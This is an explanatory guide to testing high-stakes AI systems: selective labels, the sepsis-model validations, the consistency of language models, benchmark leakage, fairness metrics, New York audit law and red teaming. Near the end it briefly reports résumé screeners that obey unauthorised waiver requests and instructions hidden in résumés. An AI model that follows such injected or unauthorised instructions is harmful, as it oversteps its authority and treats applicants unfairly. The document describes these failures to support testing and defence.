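In daily use, the agency investigates only flagged applications, so it faces the selective labels problem, in which the true outcome is unknown in some cases because of earlier decisions (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). A bank, for instance, never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The problem is common in the fields where high-impact systems operate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing.

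If an agency checks only the applications a model flags, the model's sensitivity could lie anywhere in a very wide range. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 applications, investigates the 1,000 that the model flags and finds serious errors in 350. The model's sensitivity is 100% if none of the other 9,000 contains a serious error, but under 4% if they all do. As *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out, nobody can work out a model's average error over the whole population from such data without further assumptions.

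The agency can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of unflagged applications. Suppose it checks 600 of the 9,000 and finds 10 serious errors:

1. The error rate in the sample is 10 / 600, or 1.7%, which suggests about 150 missed errors among the 9,000.
2. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 350 / (350 + 150), or 70%.
3. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.64% to 2.69%, which corresponds to between 58 and 242 missed errors.
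4. The sensitivity is therefore between 350 / (350 + 242) and 350 / (350 + 58), or between about 59% and 86%.

This calculation uses the same normal approximation as before, which is rough when the count is as low as 10. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, gives about 56% to 81%. With either method, the agency can't tell from 600 investigations whether the model meets its 60% minimum. If it checked 2,400 applications and found 40 errors, the normal approximation would give about 64% to 77%.

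The sample has to be random, because caseworkers who choose which unflagged files to check will probably choose suspicious ones and overestimate the number of missed errors. The agency should also keep paying these applicants during the check, since it has no particular reason to suspect them and about 590 of the 600 have done nothing that needs correcting.

Old test data can have the same gap. If staff had picked the company's 10,000 past applications from a larger pile because they looked suspicious, the test would not show how the model performs on ordinary applications. Readers of a vendor's results should ask how the test cases came to have known answers.

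Sometimes a random check is impossible, as when a hospital can't withhold treatment from a patient just to see what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with this problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which outcomes doctors observe. The researchers asked experts to estimate the missing outcomes and handled these cases separately from those with known outcomes. This is sensible because an expert's estimate is still a guess, and a reader may want to give it less weight.

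### An outside test of a hospital model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells health-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from its own studies at three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the AUROC was 0.63 (interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the hospital's alert setting, a score of 6 or more out of 100, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%.

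The two sets of figures differed largely because they relied on different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used definitions closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

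A later study of 77,582 stays at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), showed how much the timing matters. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment. The model had less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. But it also used clinicians' actions, such as antibiotic orders, as inputs, so some of its apparent skill came from patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The benefits model would have the same flaw if one of its inputs recorded that a caseworker had already asked for extra documents.

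The Michigan result is consistent with evidence from other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients in total and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital group can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. But at cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was only 13% to 26%. The cut-off needed to catch that share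 was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's cut-off could miss far more patients than it expected.

These better figures also have weaknesses. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed was not counted as a miss. Clinicians could also see the alerts, which may have led them to order the tests that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The team found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by hiding the new version's scores from clinicians. The new version's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis.

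As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Systems built on language models

Suppose the agency replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and its supporting letters. The test methods above still apply, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same application could be flagged one day and passed the next.

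A stable average score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, ran the same tasks five times on ten model set-ups. The average scores had a typical standard deviation of only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 49 of the 280 combinations of set-up and task passed in some runs and failed in others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, half of the 32 scenarios gave mixed results over five identical runs of one model. Scores on small tests vary more. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, ran each test three times. Almost 90% of results varied by less than one point, but a test with only 100 questions had a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points.

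For a person whose benefits depend on the answer, how much a system's answers vary on their case matters more than its average accuracy. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models, since replaced by newer ones, by repeatedly asking each the same 500 legal questions. The models gave inconsistent answers about which party should win on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a caseworker who read only one answer would have had no sign that the model might also give the opposite one.

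Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of consistency. For each task, the tester calculates the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and then (2*p* − 1)². The overall score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, a task that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. A task that always fails also scores 1, because this score measures predictability and other tests measure correctness. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, measured with this and several other indicators, had improved much less than accuracy.

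Running the same cases repeatedly is not a substitute for testing more cases. If the agency ran its 500 applications with a serious error five times each, it would have 2,500 results, and the formula for the confidence interval would give a margin of under 2 points. That margin would be too small, because the agency would still have only 500 different applications. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the effect of this mistake on 99 programming problems, with 16 models and five runs each. When every run was counted as a separate problem, the confidence intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar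 questions. The agency needs the second figure, because it will use the system on new applications.

Rewording the instructions can also change a model's answers, even when repeated runs agree. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to rank genes from the same data using two prompts with similar meanings. Some models gave very similar lists each time they ran the same prompt, but the lists from the two prompts had little in common. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), however, compared 262 questions with reworded versions and found no statistically reliable change in four models' choices. An agency therefore has to test its own system by writing several versions of the instructions that mean the same thing and counting how many applications change status. It should then settle on one tested wording and repeat the test if anyone edits it.

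Another problem is that public test questions often end up in the data used to train language models. OpenAI found that all three leading models it examined, its own and two competitors', could reproduce the original solutions or exact details of some SWE-bench Verified problems, and it has stopped reporting scores on that test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four models a few solved questions from a public test and let them keep writing. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. That adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions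 without having seen them, but two of the other models lost less than 2 points.

The researchers also gave two models 89 familiar programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Success rates fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for one model and from 83.8% to 68.0% for the other. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, so the drop is weaker evidence of leakage than a copied answer would be.

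The surest protection is to test on cases the developer has never seen. NIST began a programme in July 2026 that does this with datasets it hides from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A benefits agency already has private test material in its own files. It should run the test itself if it can, because a vendor that receives the files could use them to train the next version. If the agency has to share the files, it should draw a fresh sample for the next test.

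## Testing for discrimination

The benefits model's overall false-positive rate is 6.8%, but the rate could be much higher for a minority of applicants. To find out, a tester splits the results by characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability and compares the groups.

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Leaving ethnic origin out of a model's inputs does not prevent indirect discrimination, because an address or a work history can carry much of the same information.

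### One model, two groups

Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 test applications come from group A and 2,000 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| With a serious error | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged | 700 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 280 | 70 |
| Mistaken flags | 420 | 230 |
| Share not flagged | 91.25% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5.5% | 12.1% |
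| Precision | 40% | 23% |

To get the impact ratio, the tester divides group B's rate of favourable outcomes by group A's. Not being flagged is the favourable outcome here, so the ratio is 85 / 91.25, or 0.93. The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for one group. The model passes, but the rule is not a legal definition of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

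Equality of error rates is a different standard, which requires the model to have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in each group. The benefits model has the same sensitivity in both groups, but among applicants whose applications are in order, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group A. Group B submits 20% of the applications but receives 35% of the mistaken flags.

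This is hard to see in the impact ratio because most people in both groups are not flagged. Group B's ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the model flagged more than 27% of its applications, over three times group A's rate. If the tester compared the shares flagged instead, group B's would be 1.7 times group A's, which looks much worse than a ratio of 0.93. Readers should therefore check which outcome an impact ratio counts.

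The impact ratio remains popular in hiring because it needs no ground truth, which employers rarely have for the people they reject.

The agency should also apply its 5% limit on false positives to each group. At the higher cut-off score, the model passed with an overall rate of 4.1%, or 390 mistaken flags. If each group's share of these flags stayed the same as before, group B would receive 138 of them, and its rate would be 7.3%.

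### Chance and small groups

Both groups have a measured sensitivity of 70%, but group B's figure has a margin of error of 9 points, twice group A's, because only 100 of its applications contain a serious error. The true sensitivities could therefore differ by about 10 points in either direction. The 6.6-point gap in false-positive rates has a margin of error of only about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

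For impact ratios, American practice adds a significance test to the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96, where

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *s₁* is the selection rate of the most selected group, *s₂* is the rate of the group being examined, *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.7 but *z* is only 0.96, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If it selects 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the ratio is still 0.7 but *z* is 3.0.

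The test prevents many false alarms for employers, but it makes discrimination against small groups hard to demonstrate. If group B were divided equally into men and women, each half would have 50 serious errors, and the margin of error for sensitivity would widen to 13 points. An auditor who finds no significant gap should say how large a gap the test could have missed.

### Why the measures conflict

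A group's base rate is the share of the group that has the condition. Groups A and B have the same base rate of serious errors, 5%, so a better model could in principle perform equally well for both on every measure. When base rates differ, a model that finds any of the true cases can have the same sensitivity, precision and false-positive rate in both groups only if it produces no false positives.

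Suppose that 4% of applications from group C and 8% from group D contain a serious error, and that the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 35% in both. For 10,000 applications from each group:

1. Group C has 400 serious errors and group D has 800.
2. With a sensitivity of 70%, the model finds 280 in group C and 560 in group D.
3. With a precision of 35%, those correct flags are 35% of all flags, so the model flags 800 applications in group C and 1,600 in group D.
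4. The mistaken flags are the remaining 520 in group C and 1,040 in group D.
5. Group C has 9,600 applications without a serious error and group D has 9,200, so the false-positive rates are 5.4% and 11.3%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. With *p* for the base rate, *v* for precision and *s* for sensitivity, it is

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

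If *v* and *s* are the same in both groups and some flags are mistaken, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The agency can insist on equal false-positive rates, but then it has to accept a difference somewhere else. If group C's figures stay at 70%, 35% and 5.4%, group D's would be:

| Measures kept equal | Sensitivity in D | Precision in D | False-positive rate in D |
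|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and precision | 70% | 35% | 11.3% |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 70% | 53% | 5.4% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 34% | 35% | 5.4% |

If sensitivity and false-positive rates were equal across the two groups, a flag would be much stronger evidence of an error in group D than in group C, so caseworkers would have a reason to treat flagged people differently by group. If precision and false-positive rates were equal instead, the model would miss two-thirds of group D's serious errors.

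*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. The three requirements are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with the condition, and equal average scores across groups for people without it. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and it can come close only if the data are close to one of those cases. The proof covers any method of scoring, so the same limit applies to caseworkers who estimate risk by hand.

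COMPAS is a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from the data that ProPublica had released and found that both claims were correct. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in those data reoffended, the tool could not make high-risk ratings equally accurate for both groups and also have the same error rates for both.

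Which measure should take priority depends on what happens to the people flagged, so the choice cannot be settled mathematically. The agency delays their payments, so the false-positive rate matters most. If the agency instead used the scores to offer people help with their forms, sensitivity would matter more, because people who needed help but were not flagged would miss out.

Groups A and B have the same base rate, so a vendor cannot use base rates to explain a gap between them. Recorded base rates can also be misleading, because an agency that has investigated one group more closely will have found more of that group's errors. The test data are free of this problem only because staff investigated everyone.

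### What Local Law 144 measures

New York City's bias audit law, Local Law 144, relies on the impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the calculation in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). For a tool that selects candidates, an independent auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women, but need not examine age or disability. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must report the number of people whose group is unknown.

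The median is a poor substitute for an employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women, the selection rates are 14% and 6%, and the ratio is 0.43.

Auditors must normally use historical data from real use of the tool. They may pool data from several employers, even if those employers were filling different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the city has set no requirements for test data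 and no standard of statistical significance. Auditors may not fill gaps by guessing applicants' race or sex from other information.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad result, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and comply fully. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Because the city keeps no public collection, the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position.

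Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found nine such ratios out of 386. Both can be true because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If low ratios were scattered at random at that rate, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one. The 53% therefore does not mean that half the tools discriminate, especially as some low ratios may come from very small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

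Data quality is a bigger concern. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make clear which they used. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator. In large samples, these scores tend to produce ratios near 1 whatever the tool does. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

When data was pooled, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules permit pooling, so this may be legal, but a job applicant would learn little about how any one of those companies used the tools.

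Gerchick and colleagues also could not identify the job in 62% of the audits or the date of the tool's first use in 86%. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the rule requires. Although the law requires an audit every year, they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One auditor declared tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants.

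### How much missing data can change

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change an impact ratio. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *b*, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

b / (a + x) and (b + x) / (a + x)

Both figures assume that all the unclassified applicants belong to the group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all.

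Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known applicants from one group, and the most selected group's rate is 50%. The reported ratio is 0.80 (40% / 50%), which just meets the four-fifths threshold. If another 25 unclassified applicants all belong to the first group, its selection rate could be as low as 32% (40/125, if none of them were selected) or as high as 52% (65/125, if all of them were). The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04, so the reported figure is compatible with both clear adverse impact and a slight advantage for the group.

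An auditor can narrow this range, because the tool's decision on each unclassified applicant is known. Suppose the tool selected 10 of the 25 and rejected 15. In the worst case, only the rejected 15 belong to the group, and its selection rate is 40 / 115 (about 35%). In the best case, only the selected 10 belong to it, and its rate is 50 / 110 (about 45%). If the top group's rate stays at 50%, the ratio is between 0.70 and 0.91. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report uncertainty bounds and the selection rate of applicants who did not disclose their group.

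Under the wider bounds, 70% of the impact ratios in the data could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% if unclassified applicants were assumed to have the same demographic mix as the others. The researchers doubted that the assumption behind either figure was realistic. Many of the published ratios are too uncertain to clear a tool of discrimination, although the bounds cannot prove that it discriminates.

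### What averages across jobs conceal

Even with complete data, an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion by combining jobs that should be analyzed separately. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Software from one company, pymetrics, screened them all between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group had a ratio below 0.8.

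At the level of individual positions, however, 136 of the 772 with enough data on black applicants (17.6%) showed adverse impact against them. Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, so the researchers also applied a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests. Under that threshold, 10.6% of positions still showed adverse impact against black applicants. The corresponding figure for white applicants was 0.5%.

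Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced even though the group is at a disadvantage in finance. American guidelines assess discrimination job by job, but New York's rule does not require auditors to do so. The study had no recorded race for about 60% of applicants, but its pooled and separate results come from the same data.

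Combining the stages of a decision can have a similar effect. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But analysing each stage separately revealed five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries. The benefits agency could likewise compare how often people in each group are flagged, how long their investigations take and how often they lose the benefit. Comparing only refusal rates could miss investigations that last months longer for one group than for another.

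### Using sensitive data to find bias

A tester cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among its "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. The European Union widened one of these exceptions when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the new Article 4a, the provider of a high-risk system may use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

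- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- the provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- it controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data;
- it does not transfer the data to other parties or give them access;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
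- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The earlier provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also allows deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, to process such data under the same conditions. The suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. This extension does not oblige the newly covered providers and deployers to look for bias.

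The change helps the benefits agency, which has the applicants' files and could run the comparison itself instead of sending the files to the software company. But the ban on access by other parties could complicate an outside audit. An auditor might have to give the agency a program to run and then rely on the totals the agency returned. The deletion rule could also make it harder to repeat the test on the same people a year later.

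Legal permission doesn't help if the agency has never recorded applicants' ethnic origin. It could ask applicants to state it voluntarily and keep the answers from caseworkers, but some would decline, perhaps most often those who trust the agency least. The agency would then need the missing-data bounds.

### Do unequal outcomes show unfairness?

In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one critic objected that an audit based only on impact ratios "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". Chouldechova notes that specialists in educational and psychological testing often use a different standard, under which a test is free of predictive bias if the same score means the same thing in every group. By that standard, a typing test that one group passes less often can still be fair if it predicts performance equally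 well for everyone.

American disparate impact law has traditionally treated a gap between groups as the start of an inquiry. Knappenberger (2026) describes the steps in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The person suing shows that a specific practice causes a significant gap. The employer can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but still loses if the person suing shows that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

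In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on this subject were unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law forbids only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson disagree, arguing in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) that the office misdescribed how the standard of proof works and misread the statute. They see disparate impact doctrine as a protection against practices that exclude groups arbitrarily and without justification.

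Federal agencies are moving in the Justice Department's direction. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. These decisions do not repeal the federal statute or state and city laws, and private lawsuits continue. Dunham reports that, in a case against the hiring software company Workday, a judge ruled that the company can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because it screens applicants for its clients.

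The objection to impact ratios is partly valid, since groups can differ in ways that are relevant to a decision. It applies much less to the gap in false-positive rates between groups A and B, because everyone in that comparison submitted an application without a serious error. The agency still needs to find the cause. Perhaps people in group B more often have several part-time jobs, and the model treats irregular income as a warning sign. The company could retrain the model without that input and test it again. If group B's false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 7% while overall sensitivity fell only from 70% to 69%, the agency would struggle to justify keeping the original model.

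A quicker fix would be to set a higher cut-off score for group B, but then the agency would treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. That may be direct discrimination, and American law has banned group-specific cut-offs on employment tests since 1991. Any correction also needs checking after launch, because a model that looks fair in testing may not stay fair in use, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model.

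## Testing under unusual conditions, misuse and component changes

The tests so far used applications like those the agency already receives, and every component worked as it did when the company built the system. In daily use, people send blurred scans, new kinds of claimant appear, some people try to cheat, and suppliers replace components. A stress test deliberately creates these conditions so that the agency can find failures before they delay payments.

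### Altered and degraded inputs

The tester takes cases with known answers and changes something that should not affect the decision. For the benefits model, the change could be a poorer scan, a date in another format, a misspelt employer's name or an angrier covering letter. The tester scores both versions of each case and counts how many decisions change and how many get worse.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to medical triage, the process of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They rewrote cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the description more emotional or more hesitant, which produced 6,232 versions including the originals. Five language models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral, and ten physicians judged a large subset for comparison.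 On unaltered cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the patient's language was more colourful.

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, which might change the right answer. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. Newer models have replaced all five models tested, so a buyer today can learn more from the method than from the scores.

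Before the test, the agency should list the alterations it will make to the files, based on what goes wrong with real ones, and set the number of cases for each. It can stop testing once it has run them all. A pass shows only that the model can handle those alterations, usually one at a time. A model that handles a blurred scan and a missing date separately may still fail on a file that has both.

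### People and settings missing from the test data

The company's 10,000 test applications may include very few from self-employed people and none from offices where staff type up paper forms. The tester collects cases from each underrepresented or missing group or setting and repeats the main test on each one separately. To estimate a false-positive rate of 4% to within 1 percentage point, the tester needs about 1,500 applications from each group that contain no serious error.

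Test results can change when the same cases are presented differently. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the completed records of 425 emergency patients. The models' agreement with the correct urgency level was between 0.59 and 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers then gave the models simulated conversations between a nurse and each patient, a few exchanges at a time, and every model did worse at every stage than it had with the records. On 50 of these conversations, the models and three emergency clinicians could choose when they had heard enough to decide. The best model scored 0.295, and all three clinicians scored above 0.88.

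A language model wrote those conversations, so real interviews might give different figures. But the models also did worse on 50 conversations that clinicians wrote. A hospital that tested a model only on completed records could badly overestimate how well it would work during an interview.

No list of groups and settings is complete, so the tester also needs a way to decide when to stop looking for new ones. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives a simple rule. The tester draws cases at random and notes every new kind of difficulty. If *T* cases in a row reveal nothing new, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one will is at most

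1 − 0.05^(1/*T*), or roughly 3 / *T*

After 300 such cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, which could still mean hundreds of failures a year at an agency that receives 60,000 applications. The rule does not hold if the mix of applications changes, the cases are closely related, someone filters them first, or staff stop reporting failures. Underreporting is easy to miss because a drop in reports can look like progress.

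### Deliberate attempts to cause failure

In red teaming, people try to make a system break its own rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that the term now covers a broad range of practices, some hard to distinguish from ordinary automated tests. A red team for the benefits system might play an applicant who wants to avoid a flag or a caseworker who wants to harm a particular claimant. Security testing overlaps with red teaming and also covers the surrounding software, including who can read the files, change the cut-off score or alter a submitted application.

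Testers vary the attacker's role, access and methods. They record which rules they broke, how much effort that took and how serious the result would be. They choose the attempts most likely to work, so the share that succeeds does not measure the share of ordinary users who would be affected.

The type of test can greatly affect an AI application's risk score. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed questions, with red teams and with people using them normally. The red teams counted both releasing forbidden content and withholding permitted content as failures. NIST (2025) gives example scores out of 10, where a higher score means more risk. A travel planner scored 0.7 with fixed questions, 2.9 with red teams and 2.4 in normal use, while a meal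 planner scored 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8 respectively. The fixed questions made the travel planner look safer than it was in normal use and the meal planner look riskier. The meal planner's 6.3 is a rough figure because it is based on only eight questions.

A test of misuse should also check that permitted actions still work. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested résumé screeners built on four language models. When the instructions contained only the hiring rule, the screeners followed an unauthorised employee's request to waive a requirement about 65% of the time. Adding rules about who could change what reduced this to 6%, and labelling the employee's text as a request as well reduced it to about 1%. The researchers also checked that authorised administrators could still grant exceptions, because a screener that refused every request would seem secure without being usable.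 Applicants can also hide instructions in their résumés, and one model kept following these despite a defence that worked well for the other three.

A test that finds no failures is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Bandana Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that if a system fails on 1% of attempts, 299 independent attempts have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. By the same formula, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 attempts, so it is usually impractical to prove that a rare failure is absent.

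The result also depends on whether the team can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Suppose its campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1). If the campaign would instead break the safe system 85% of the time, a failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 / 0.1). An agency can check this by also giving the team a copy of the system with a known weakness.

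The agency should agree in advance on the hours, the level of access and a condition for stopping. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing self-driving software in simulation, allows testers to stop only when recent runs have added little coverage and found few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure rate has a narrow margin of error. The last condition suits random tests better than red teaming, but a red team could use the other two. A pass is weak evidence that the system would withstand attackers who have more time, better access or a method nobody has thought of yet.

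### When the model is only one part of the system

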